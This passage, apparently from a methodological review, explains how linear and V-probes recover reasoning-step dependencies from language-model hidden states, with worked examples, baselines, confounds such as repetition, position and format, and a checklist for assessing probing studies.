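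For distance, the probe takes the difference between two statement vectors, number by number, drops the minus signs and computes a weighted sum:

distance score = a·|z_u − z_v|

Suppose the two vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 2), and the weights are (0.5, 0.8, 1). The absolute differences are 2, 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.8. If the gold distance is 2, the squared error is 0.04. Training minimises this error over the pairs with a gold distance. Swapping the two statements gives the same score, so the probe can't show which one comes first. Some weights may be negative, and then the score can fall below zero and is no longer a distance in the geometric sense.

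The adjacency probe, also of rank one, gives a pair of statements a score S, which a standard formula converts to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−S). With y = 1 for adjacent pairs and y = 0 for the others, the weighted cross-entropy loss is

−β y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Because adjacent pairs are rare, the weight β makes errors on them count more. In a graph with 45 adjacent pairs and 390 others, setting β to 390/45, about 8.7, gives the two groups equal total weight. This also inflates the predicted probabilities. A well-fitted probe then outputs p = 0.5 for pairs that are adjacent only about 10% of the time, so 0.5 isn't necessarily a sensible cut-off for drawing an arrow.

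### From scores to a graph

To rebuild a graph, the January version takes the statement with the highest depth score as the answer node. It then draws an arrow between two statements if their distance score and the gap between their depth scores are both below set thresholds. The arrow runs from the lower depth score to the higher one, which rules out cycles. Depth has a similar role in syntax, where a distance probe can predict which words are linked but not which word in each pair is the head (*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, 2020).

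These thresholds work badly for arrows that skip several steps. In one of the paper's test problems, a direct arrow ran from a given fact to the answer. The reconstruction included this arrow at layer 7 of Qwen3-14B but had lost it by layer 15, because the probes at the later layer more accurately scored the two statements as far apart.

The October version also uses the adjacency scores. It first gives every statement except the answer node its best outgoing arrow, then uses thresholds to add further arrows. If these first arrows all lead to deeper statements, every statement has a path to the answer. That suits gold graphs from which annotators have removed unused steps, but it would give an abandoned side calculation an arrow it shouldn't have.

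As an invented example, suppose the depth scores put the Jayden statements in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The procedure correctly picks statement 5 as the answer node. Suppose the best outgoing arrows are 1→3, 3→5, 2→4 and 4→5, and the thresholds admit one more, 1→4. Three of these five arrows are in the published graph, which has four:

precision = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = 3/4 = 0.75

graph F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

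The missing arrow is 3→4. The arrow 1→4 is wrong because statement 4 depends on statement 1 only indirectly, but graph F1 penalises it as heavily as an arrow with no basis. If the gold graph included the disputed arrow 2→3, F1 would fall to 0.60. No choice of thresholds could recover that arrow, because the depth scores put statement 3 before statement 2.

Two details can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Zhong and colleagues report each layer's F1 at the best-performing thresholds, which is optimistic unless the thresholds were chosen on separate development problems. The January description also includes only pairs with a "defined" predicted distance. A linear probe returns a number for any pair, so a new study has to avoid using the gold graph to decide which pairs are defined. That list would already reveal, for instance, that no path joins statements 1 and 2.

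### H-probes

Dawes and colleagues first reduce the size of the hidden states. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and keep the top 10. In most layers, these hold about 90% of the variance. Each hidden state becomes a vector x of ten numbers, and the distance probe learns a matrix B that projects it into a space of 2 to 5 dimensions:

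distance score = ‖Bx_u − Bx_v‖

This is ordinary Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points. Training minimises the squared difference from the gold distance. With five dimensions, B has only 50 weights. For depth, Dawes and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the ten numbers to the depth labels and adds a small penalty for large weights:

sum of (w·x − depth)² + 0.01 × ‖w‖²

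In the tree task, they give errors on rare depths more weight, because most of the sampled nodes lie at depth 2.

Hewitt and Manning instead fitted squared distance, which they found consistently performed better than plain distance. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes squared distance as the natural choice for trees. Suppose each link in a tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, two nodes k links apart are √k apart in space, so their squared distance is exactly k. This construction takes one dimension per link, so a full binary tree of depth 2, which has six links, takes six dimensions. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) shows small trees embedded in this way, and notes that more complicated ones need more than three dimensions.

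Plain distance can't represent every tree exactly, however many dimensions the space has. Take a node with three neighbours. Each neighbour should be 1 from the node and 2 from the other neighbours. Two neighbours can meet these conditions only if the node lies exactly halfway between them, which can't be true of all three pairs. The depth-2 trees have such nodes, each with a parent and two children. This matters less because Dawes and colleagues score only the nodes on the path the model gives as its answer, and a single shortest path can lie along a straight line, where plain distances are exact. The two-step problems join two shortest paths, so the route may branch, and if it does, some error is unavoidable.

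Dawes and colleagues also keep the probe's subspace small because they want to remove it from the hidden states while the model runs (ablation) and see whether performance suffers. Going from 10 principal components to 50 made the probe's predictions substantially more accurate, so the top 10 evidently miss part of the signal. But ablation with 50 components changed the model's output scores much less than with 10. They interpret this as a sign that larger subspaces mix relevant structure with noise, and they present 10 as a convenient setting rather than the true size of the representation.

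Another possible explanation is that a probe using later principal components relies on directions along which the hidden states, by construction, vary little. Removing such a direction may barely change the hidden states, and in that case a small effect on the output would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the information. Researchers can check this by reporting how much each ablation changes the hidden states as well as the output. If decoding is the only goal, the results give no reason to stop at 10 components.

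### Appended text or the model's own words

In their main set-up, Zhong and colleagues append the text of each statement, which tests whether the model can work out where a step belongs from the problem alone. On GSM8K, Dawes and colleagues instead use the solution the model has written and average the hidden states over each step. Their probe therefore tests how the model represents a step after writing the ones before it.

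Appended text is easier to control than the model's own solution. Every statement comes directly after the problem, so its depth can't be inferred from its position, and every node in the gold graph has hidden states to average. In the model's own solution, later steps usually have greater depth, so a probe might learn little more than a step's position in the text. But studying how a model solves problems requires looking at the solutions it writes, and appended statements may use wording the model would never produce.

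Using the model's own words requires matching them to the gold graph, which is difficult because a model may state a result twice, phrase it differently or skip it. When Zhong and colleagues changed hidden states during generation, they had to realign the text spans as the solution grew. Even in the tree task, where the model only had to end with a list of node labels, Dawes and colleagues recovered hidden states for 71.9% of cases with their smallest reasoning model and 92.4% with their largest. If matching fails more often on difficult problems, leaving out the failures makes the probe's task easier.

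A step can also be represented by the hidden state at its end instead of an average over its tokens. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this when probing for properties such as the arithmetic operation a step performs. At the end of "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old", attention can draw on the whole statement, but at "In" it can't draw on the 7, which comes later. An average includes the hidden states from both positions. However, the final token may be a full stop, and its hidden state also has to help predict what comes next. Running both versions takes little extra compute because they can use the same saved hidden states.

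The most informative design is to train a probe on appended statements and test it on the model's own text, where position relates to the labels differently than in training. If the probe still works, that would suggest the two settings share a representation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the change in wording and context could also cause it.

### Linear or more flexible probes

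Hewitt and Manning used a square matrix B, which has just over a million weights for BERT-large. A rank-one probe on the same hidden states has 1,024. They also tried smaller matrices and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses 64. Zhong and colleagues' probes are very restrictive by comparison. If one fails, the structure might still be present across several dimensions, so the test is worth repeating at ranks such as 4, 16 and 64.

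Neural-network probes can fit relationships that a weighted sum can't. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) trained two- and three-layer distance probes alongside a linear one, and reported that deeper versions of the depth probe gave results similar to the linear version. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) makes the distance function non-linear without changing the number of parameters. Dawes and colleagues mention hyperbolic probes, which measure distance in a curved space. These typically took at least 6,000 training steps, compared with 1,500 for Euclidean probes, and were more sensitive to their settings.

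Hewitt and Manning kept their probe simple to test a specific claim about the geometry of the hidden states, although they accepted that a deep network would almost certainly recover more links. The same reasoning supports using a linear probe for the main result on step dependencies and a more flexible one as a supplement. A large gap between the two probes' results would mean either that the structure is present in a non-linear form or that the flexible probe is working out part of the structure from the problem text.

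### Ranking, regression or classification

Zhong and colleagues compared three ways to train the depth probe. Ranking is the method described above. Regression fits the same weighted sum to the depth number itself, and classification treats each depth from 0 to 5 as a separate category. Ranking and regression gave similar results across the layers of Qwen3-14B, although ranking was more stable in the final ones. Classification was consistently worse at identifying the answer node.

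Part of the reason is probably that classification ignores order. If the true depth is 5, the loss depends only on the probability given to category 5, so it makes no difference whether the rest goes to 4 or to 0. A regression probe has to predict the length of the whole solution as well as a statement's place in it, because the answer node has depth 3 in the Jayden graph but might have depth 8 in a longer problem. Ranking only compares statements within a graph. It is better for recovering order, while regression suits a study that needs depth predicted as a number of steps.

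The loss also affects which scores a probe does well on. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared Hewitt and Manning's distance probe with a probe of the same size trained to predict links. The link-trained probe recovered more links, but the distance-trained probe's predictions correlated better with distances in the tree. An adjacency probe is therefore likely to do well on graph F1, and a distance probe on distance correlation, even when both use the same hidden states. A fair comparison between language models uses the same loss and the same score for each model.

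### Choosing layers

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best one. This overstates performance if they choose the layer using the test problems. If all 40 layers of a model had the same true score and each measurement had an independent random error of 0.02, the highest measurement would exceed the true score by about 0.04 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real excess is likely to be smaller. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing layers and that their best-layer figures may be too high.

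The remedy is to choose the layer on development problems and score that layer once on the test set. The results should still show the scores for all layers, since a broad plateau is more convincing than a single high point. *Derivational Probing* (2025) also uses a summary from earlier research called the expected layer. This is the average of the layer numbers, each weighted by how much the score improves when the probe gains access to that layer. If layers 10 and 20 each added half of the total improvement, the expected layer would be 15. The expected layer describes where information builds up, but it would be a poor rule for choosing a layer to probe, because most of the improvement can come well before the peak.

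### Scores for each graph or for all statements together

Zhong and colleagues compute a Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders, within each graph and then average over graphs. Pooling the statements from all graphs first can give a probe credit for distinguishing longer graphs from shorter ones, even if it can't order the statements within a graph. For example, one graph might have a statement at each depth from 0 to 3 and another a statement at each depth from 0 to 9. A probe that scores every statement 1.5 in the short graph and 4.5 in the long graph has learned nothing about order, but its pooled Pearson correlation with the gold depths is still 0.48, because statements in the longer graph have greater depths on average.

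Scores computed within each graph avoid this problem, but ties in depth can keep them below 1. Statements 2 and 3 in the Jayden problem have the same depth, and a probe will almost never predict exactly the same value for both. Even a perfect probe therefore reaches a Spearman correlation of only 0.97 on this graph, and the maximum is lower for graphs with more ties. A study can compute the maximum for its own graphs and report it next to the result.

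Averaging over graphs also gives a five-statement problem as much weight as a thirty-statement one. Hewitt and Manning handled a similar imbalance by averaging first over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Graph F1 can be averaged by graph size in the same way, with separate results for small and large graphs, since one wrong arrow lowers F1 far more in a graph of four arrows than in a graph of forty.

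## Checking that the probe is not reading surface cues

When a probe gives "Jayden is 4 years old now" a higher depth score than "Ernesto is 11 years old now", the scores may reflect where the two statements fit in the solution. They may also reflect surface cues, since the problem states Ernesto's age almost word for word and asks for Jayden's. A probe could use either cue to order the statements correctly without any information about the steps between them. Researchers test for such cues by removing something, such as the problem text or the model's training, and checking whether the probe's score falls.

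### The baselines

Zhong and colleagues use three baselines. The first gives the model the step text without the problem, so any remaining score comes from the wording of the statement. For example, sentences with the word "total" may often be final answers. The second replaces the hidden states with a bag of words, which records the words in a statement but not their order or context. The third keeps the hidden states and randomly permutes the depth, distance and adjacency labels.

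On ProofWriter, the probes did substantially better with the normal hidden states than in any of these conditions. The step text alone gave a weak signal, the bag of words gave a weaker one, and shuffled labels reduced the scores to about chance. The two text baselines were slightly stronger on GSM8K. Zhong and colleagues think this is because GSM8K's statements are less tightly controlled. Out of context, a sentence from a word problem often reveals more than ProofWriter statements such as "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is young."

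These results rule out the step's wording as the main source of the scores. The probe could still be using surface cues that depend on the step and the problem together. Removing the problem can't test for this, because it removes those cues along with the information about reasoning.

Dawes and colleagues compare their probes only with shuffled labels, which is the weakest of these tests. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B has 5,120 weights, generally enough to fit random labels for 4,000 training statements exactly. But random labels have no relation to the hidden states, so a probe of any size will score at about chance on new problems. The training score with shuffled labels therefore measures how well the probe can fit noise, and the test score estimates chance accuracy.

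Neither number shows what information the real probe used. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to the reasoning, but also to wording, repetition and position. A probe that relied entirely on one of those cues would beat the shuffled baseline just as convincingly.

Neither study tries an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random parameters. This baseline shows how much a probe can get from the input words after random mixing. The probe's accuracy can be surprisingly high, as it was for Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that a linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% on untrained layers above ELMo's word vectors and 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer. For step dependencies, the baseline would require one more pass to extract hidden states. It would still leave some questions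 open, because models probably learn to notice copied text during training, an ability an untrained model would also lack.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a more demanding test of what a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences by recognising each word and remembering its label. They call predicting these labels a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

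| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger network could learn arbitrary labels for most of the vocabulary. The network in the last row also has a second hidden layer. For syntax trees, where the probe must find each word's parent, the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was slightly negative.

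Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps it guess the part of speech. Similarly, the layer with the highest score for step depth could be one where the probe can most easily read a cue that helps it guess the depth.

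*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The labels were random, but the model may have contributed information that made them easier to learn, so the control score doesn't necessarily reflect the probe's learning alone.

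The choice of criterion may not matter much in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and a rival measure largely agreed on part-of-speech tagging in three languages. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly it helps encode the labels, and reports that this measure was stable across ten probe settings, unlike accuracy. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the standard baseline. It describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, which would also fit shuffled labels, so a study that reports a control task should specify how it assigned the labels.

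Neither of the 2026 papers on reasoning graphs reports selectivity. For ProofWriter, a control task could assign each adjective a random depth, so that statements with "green" always have depth 4 and statements with "young" always have depth 1. The dataset uses few adjectives, so a probe with 5,120 weights could easily memorise a depth for each. A high control score would therefore show that the probe can memorise depths, but not that it did so on the real task, where the depth of statements with "green" varies between problems. GSM8K statements rarely recur, so a control task for that dataset would have to assign random depths by something more common, such as the verb or the unit.

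### How much adjacency follows from depth

An adjacency probe can do well without information about individual arrows if the hidden states encode the depth of each statement. Every statement except the answer node has an arrow to a statement exactly one level deeper, because that is the next step on its longest path to the answer. Zhong and colleagues count the pairs of statements in their ProofWriter test set by difference in depth.

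| Difference in depth | Pairs | Adjacent pairs | Share adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |
| Total | 17,904 | 6,598 | 36.9% |

Suppose a rule calls two statements adjacent whenever their true depths differ by exactly one:

precision = 5,425/6,026 = 0.90

recall = 5,425/6,598 = 0.82

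F1 = 2 × 5,425 / (6,026 + 6,598) = 0.86

On the Jayden graph, the same rule finds all four arrows and adds one between statements 1 and 2, for an F1 of 0.89.

A probe has to estimate depth from the hidden states, so in practice the rule would score lower. But an adjacency F1 of, say, 0.80 on these pairs could come entirely from slightly inaccurate depth estimates. Such a score would reflect real information about the graph, but it wouldn't be separate evidence that the model represents which statement depends on which.

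Comparing adjacent and non-adjacent pairs with the same difference in depth would isolate that evidence. Zhong and colleagues measure this with average precision, for which random guessing scores about the share of pairs that are adjacent. However, they rescale the results so that each group's worst layer is 0 and its best layer is 1. For pairs two levels apart, a rise from 0.11 to 0.13 would look the same as a rise from 0.11 to 0.90. The chart shows at which layers adjacency becomes easier to recover, but the original values are needed to tell whether it ever becomes easy.

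A new study should also rebuild its graphs using only the depth scores, choosing the cut-offs on development problems, and compare the resulting graph F1 with the full method's.

### Statements that repeat the problem

The given facts appear word for word in the problem, but conclusions usually don't. For example, the ProofWriter text contains "Fiona is cold" but not "Fiona is green", although "Fiona" and "green" both appear in it. A model that has just read the problem can probably detect this difference, because a copied sentence is easy to predict. Neither paper tests whether the depth probe uses this cue, so the analysis below is based on the two example graphs, not on experimental results.

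A detector that scores a statement 0 if it repeats the problem and 1 if it doesn't has no information about the order of the conclusions. Its scores still have a Spearman correlation with the gold depths of 0.65 on the Fiona graph, which has one given fact and five conclusions, and 0.74 on the Jayden graph, which has two given facts and three conclusions.

The three baselines used by Zhong and colleagues can't rule out that the probe detects only repetition between the problem and the statement, because all three scores would fall even if it did. The step-text baseline leaves out the problem, so the model has nothing to compare the statement with. The bag-of-words baseline also represents only the statement, and shuffling the labels makes repetition useless for predicting them.

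Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation. In one example that Zhong and colleagues show, the depth scores at layer 22 put the intermediate conclusions almost perfectly in order, which the detector couldn't do. To find out how much it contributes across the test set, a study could:

- report the detector's own correlation next to the probe's
- calculate the probe's correlation separately for given facts and for conclusions
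- paraphrase the given facts before appending them, for example "Ernesto's current age is 11"
- use the average probability the model gives to the statement's tokens as another baseline, since this also captures less exact repetition

The same problem affects measurements made while the model is writing. Zhong and colleagues let a model write part of its solution, append the statements from the gold graph, and train new probes for each length of partial solution. By the later measurements, the model may already have written "Fiona is young", in which case the appended statement repeats part of the solution. The probe's score could rise during generation because more of the answer is in the text. Testing only statements that the model hasn't yet written would remove this cue.

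### Steps that come later in the text

In a written solution, later steps tend to be deeper. If a model wrote the five Jayden statements in their listed order, their positions, 1 to 5, would correlate at 0.97 with the gold depths. Zhong and colleagues avoid this cue in their main experiments by appending each statement directly to the problem, but they report no control for it when they read hidden states from the model's own text.

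On GSM8K, Dawes and colleagues use only the model's own text and don't compare the depth probe with a step's position in the solution or the distance probe with the number of steps between two statements. Their depth correlations there are moderate, so a plain count of steps might match or beat them.

Position may be an even better cue in their artificial tree task, where the model's answer is a shortest path. Any part of a shortest path is also a shortest path, so two nodes three places apart in a correct answer are three links apart in the tree. So when the model answers correctly, a probe that read only position could predict every distance perfectly on the half of the dataset that asks for a single path.

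Reliance on position could explain two other findings. The probe was more accurate on correct answers. Dawes and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure matters for the task, but position could also be a worse guide in incorrect answers, where neighbouring labels may not be neighbours in the tree. The distance probe also transferred well from trees of depth 1 and 2 to trees of depth 3 and 4, while the depth probe transferred poorly. Position gives the right distance on a path in a tree of any size but has no such fixed relation to depth. Dawes and colleagues suggest instead that distance depends on local geometry, while depth needs a stable reference to the root.

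Their two-step problems can help separate position from structure, because a route made of two shortest paths can visit the same node twice. The two visits are then some distance apart in the text but at distance zero in the tree. Dawes and colleagues show several examples where the hidden states for repeated visits lie close together, but they chose these examples for their quality. Testing the distance probe only on pairs where position and tree distance disagree would be much more informative.

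Researchers could do something similar on GSM8K by having the model process the same solution in two valid orders. If a problem has two independent calculations whose results are combined at the end, either can come first. Swapping them doesn't change the dependency graph, so depth scores that follow the new order would indicate that the probe relies on position. A simpler check is to evaluate the probe only on pairs of steps where the later step is shallower in the graph.

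A step's position can be a strong baseline. In a related study, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted a model from different points in each solution to look for the step after which it almost never recovers to reach a correct answer. They then trained probes to find this step without restarts, and compared each probe with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe trained directly on these steps did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs on the same 2,289 test solutions.

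The labels came from only a few restarts at each point, and some of the hidden states came from the wrong position in the text, so a better probe may still succeed. An average of five probes beat the length rule in one of two training set-ups. Still, without the length rule as a comparison, these probes might have appeared to locate errors in the reasoning.

Subhnil and colleagues also compared hidden states at the critical step with those at other steps from the same solution at a similar relative position. A study of step dependencies could compare steps of different depth in the same way.

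### Words and numbers that steps share

A conclusion often shares names, objects or numbers with the steps it depends on, so a probe for adjacency might detect similar wording rather than dependence. On the Jayden graph, joining every pair of statements that mention the same person would produce six arrows, three of them correct. This gives an F1 of 0.60, barely better than the 0.57 from joining all ten pairs, so shared names are a weak cue here.

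Numbers can be a stronger cue, since an equation often contains the earlier result it uses. Zhong and colleagues exclude equations from their GSM8K annotations, but Dawes and colleagues use whatever the model writes, so shared numbers may help their distance probe. As a baseline, a study could link each step to the most recent earlier step that shares a number with it. It could then test the probe on adjacent steps with no number in common, and on steps that use the same number for unrelated quantities.

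### When the labels follow the format

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to claims about reasoning based on probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset, so the probe could have succeeded just by distinguishing the datasets.

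The researchers then used a regression to remove the effects of dataset, number of answer options and response length from the hidden states. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because dataset and reasoning type are the same label in this design, so removing one also removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have removed genuine signal. They leave to future work a test that removes only the number of options and the response length.

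They also report that a classifier given only the number of options predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, which looks wrong. Only αNLI has two options, so the classifier could identify all of its problems and guess one type for the rest, which would give about 67% accuracy.

Their evidence shows that the original 100% can't be taken as evidence of separate types of reasoning. The lesson is to vary the reasoning while keeping the format the same. There appears to be no published reply, but Subhnil and colleagues cite the result and test their own probe's score after removing five properties of the problem and solution.

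The probes by Zhong and colleagues are less exposed to this objection because they compare statements within one problem. A probe can't use differences between GSM8K and ProofWriter to decide which of two statements about Fiona is deeper. Within a problem, though, the given facts and the conclusions can still differ in form. A study could remove measures of repetition, length and position from the hidden states, but if one of these measures almost coincides with depth, the study would face the same difficulty as Sahoo and colleagues. In a straight-chain solution, removing position would also remove depth. Comparing steps that differ in depth but match on the cue avoids this problem.

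### Splits, layers and imbalanced labels

Statements from one problem share most of their input, so they all have to go in either the training data or the test data. Splitting by problem may not be enough on ProofWriter, which asks several questions about the same facts and rules. Zhong and colleagues use separate training, development and test data, but don't report whether they kept these questions together.

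Small artificial problems can also repeat. The tree dataset by Dawes and colleagues includes 61 single-path problems on three-node trees. There are six ways to label such a tree and six choices of start and end, which makes only 36 different problems, so at least 25 of the 61 are duplicates. The researchers split the examples at random, so some duplicates probably ended up on both sides of the split. The effect is likely to be small because three-node trees make up only 83 of the 1,000 examples, but removing duplicates before splitting would have avoided it.

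Layers and thresholds for baselines should also be chosen on development problems. Zhong and colleagues compare peak scores across layers, which gives the main method and the step-text baseline about 40 chances each at a high score, but the bag-of-words baseline only one. The gaps they report are probably too large for this to explain. Subhnil and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing layers using a different label, whether the final answer was correct, before testing for the property they were studying.

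Imbalanced labels make some scores look better than they are. In the ProofWriter table, labeling every pair adjacent gives an F1 of 0.54, so a probe that scores 0.60 would be doing poorly. Among pairs two or more levels apart, labeling none adjacent gives an accuracy of 90% but finds no arrows. A study should report the scores of these fixed rules on its own data.

### Simple and complex probes

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments with control tasks, linear probes were the most selective and didn't need careful tuning. The neural network probe often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, apparently because it combined the signs of a name with the final "s". Linear probes made this mistake less often. If this explanation is right, the neural network probe was working out a label from separate clues instead of finding one in the hidden states.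 Dawes and colleagues cite this work as a reason to use linear probes.

But simple probes can miss information. On syntax trees, the best network tuned for selectivity still reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some of the information about trees isn't available to the simpler probe. The same could be true of a reasoning graph.

Even a simple probe can also rely on a surface cue that is already in the hidden states. The probe that separated three datasets with 100% accuracy was linear, and one weighted sum could be enough to read a step's position. Every type of probe therefore needs controls for repetition, position and format.

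### A checklist for judging a paper

- **Baselines:** The study tests the step text without the problem and an untrained copy of the model. Shuffled labels alone are not enough.
- **Control task:** If the study reports selectivity, it says how it assigned the random labels and whether a probe could learn them by memorising words.
- **Adjacency:** The score beats a rule based on the probe's own depth scores, and the study gives unscaled results for pairs with the same difference in depth.
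- **Repetition:** The depth probe can order conclusions among themselves, not just separate them from given facts.
- **Position:** If the hidden states come from the model's own text, the probe beats a count of steps and still works where text order and depth disagree.
- **Wording:** The probe finds arrows between steps that share no distinctive words or numbers.
- **Format:** The labels vary within one dataset and one problem format.
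- **Data split:** Questions about the same facts, solutions to the same problem and exact duplicates stay on one side of the split.
- **Choices:** The researchers chose the layer, thresholds and type of probe without using the test problems, and gave the baselines the same number of attempts.
- **Size of the gain:** The study compares the probe with the strongest baseline that uses no hidden states, and sets the minimum gain in advance. Subhnil and colleagues required 0.05 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Their probe for wrong answers scored 0.81 at both model sizes, while a classifier using eleven features of the text scored 0.78 and 0.77, so by their own standard it fell short.

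## What probes find in arithmetic word problems

The most accurate readings of dependencies so far come from small models trained only on iGSM, the artificial word problems whose generator keeps a dependency graph. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained these models from scratch and probed their hidden states before and during a solution. Researchers who probed general-purpose models on GSM8K found signs of similar structure, but those results are harder to interpret. Others have looked for the intermediate numbers themselves, such as the 14 and the 7 in the Jayden problem.

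### Models that learn to skip unneeded steps

iGSM problems are about things that contain other things, such as schools with classrooms and classrooms with backpacks. The generator picks the inputs for each quantity, writes a sentence for each one it has to define, and shuffles the sentences so that their order doesn't reveal the order of the calculation. The question comes last in one version of the data and first in another.

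Ye and colleagues mainly used the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, and changed only how it encodes token positions. They trained some models on problems of up to 15 operations and others on up to 21. The models solved about 99% of new problems within those ranges and most longer problems, with up to 32 operations. A solution counted only if every step was correct, and no test problem shared its solution pattern with a training problem.

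The training solutions include only the calculations needed for the answer. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The solution computes X = 5 and Y = 7 and never mentions E. On ordinary test problems, the trained models' correct solutions contained an average of 0.00 unneeded operations. A model has to determine that it needs X but not E without writing out a plan, so Ye and colleagues looked for the plan in the hidden states.

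### V-probing

An ordinary probe predicts one fixed property, such as a statement's depth. The question "Does E depend on X?" has names in place of E and X, and iGSM has around 100,000 possible names. Ye and colleagues therefore put the names into the model's input, a method they call V-probing (V for "variable"). They cut the text off at the point they want to study, then add a start marker, the name or names, and an end marker. A linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state at the end marker.

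This input looks unlike anything in the training data, so the researchers also train a small change to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They limit the change to rank 8 and freeze the rest of the model.

The probes cover six properties. The last column of the table gives the correct results for the example above once the model has written "X = 5".

| Property | What the probe has to predict | Example |
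|---|---|---|
| Dependency | whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | E depends on X; Y doesn't depend on E |
| Necessity | whether the answer requires A | true for X and Y, false for E |
| Known | whether the solution has already computed A | true only for X |
| Value | the value of A, if the solution has computed it | 5 for X |
| Ready | whether the next sentence could compute A | true for Y and E |
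| Ready and necessary | whether A meets both conditions | true only for Y |

Ye and colleagues test all six properties before the solution starts. They test all except dependency and necessity again after sentences of the solution. When the question comes last, they test dependency before the model has read the question.

A V-probe can learn more than a single weighted sum can. With GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a rank-8 change to the embeddings has about 408,000 trainable parameters, and the training runs used up to 25.6 million examples. As a check, Ye and colleagues trained the same probe on a network with random parameters, a baseline missing from both 2026 studies of reasoning graphs. The probe did clearly worse on that network, except on some of the hardest problems, so it can't produce the results without a trained network.

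The baseline doesn't show whether the trained network computes all the dependencies before it reads any question, as Ye and colleagues conclude. The two names come after the problem, and 12 trained layers process them with the whole problem available through attention, so the network might trace the path from E to X only when it reaches those names. In that case, the ability would still come from its training on iGSM, but the dependency wouldn't have been in the hidden states beforehand.

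### Dependencies the answer doesn't need

About 83% of the pairs have no dependency, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always predicting "no". Ye and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for pairs with and without a dependency. When the answer didn't need quantity A, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.7% for both kinds of pair at every problem length.

Nothing in the training solutions directly rewards this, because they never compute such quantities. When the question comes last, a plausible explanation is that any quantity might be the one asked about, so it could help the model to prepare for all of them. That doesn't explain the more surprising result when the question comes first. The model could then ignore E from the start, but accuracy was still at least 97.8%.

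In these tests, unlike in the gold graphs, a dependency can run through any number of other quantities, so a probe could find every indirect dependency without identifying all the direct ones. In the ProofWriter example, deleting the arrow from "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is nice" leaves the longer path through "young", "smart" and "red", so every pair keeps the same label. The readiness probe can't distinguish graphs that differ only in such an arrow either, because in a valid solution a quantity's direct inputs are all available exactly when all its direct and indirect inputs are. So none of the six probes tests for arrows that skip intermediate steps.

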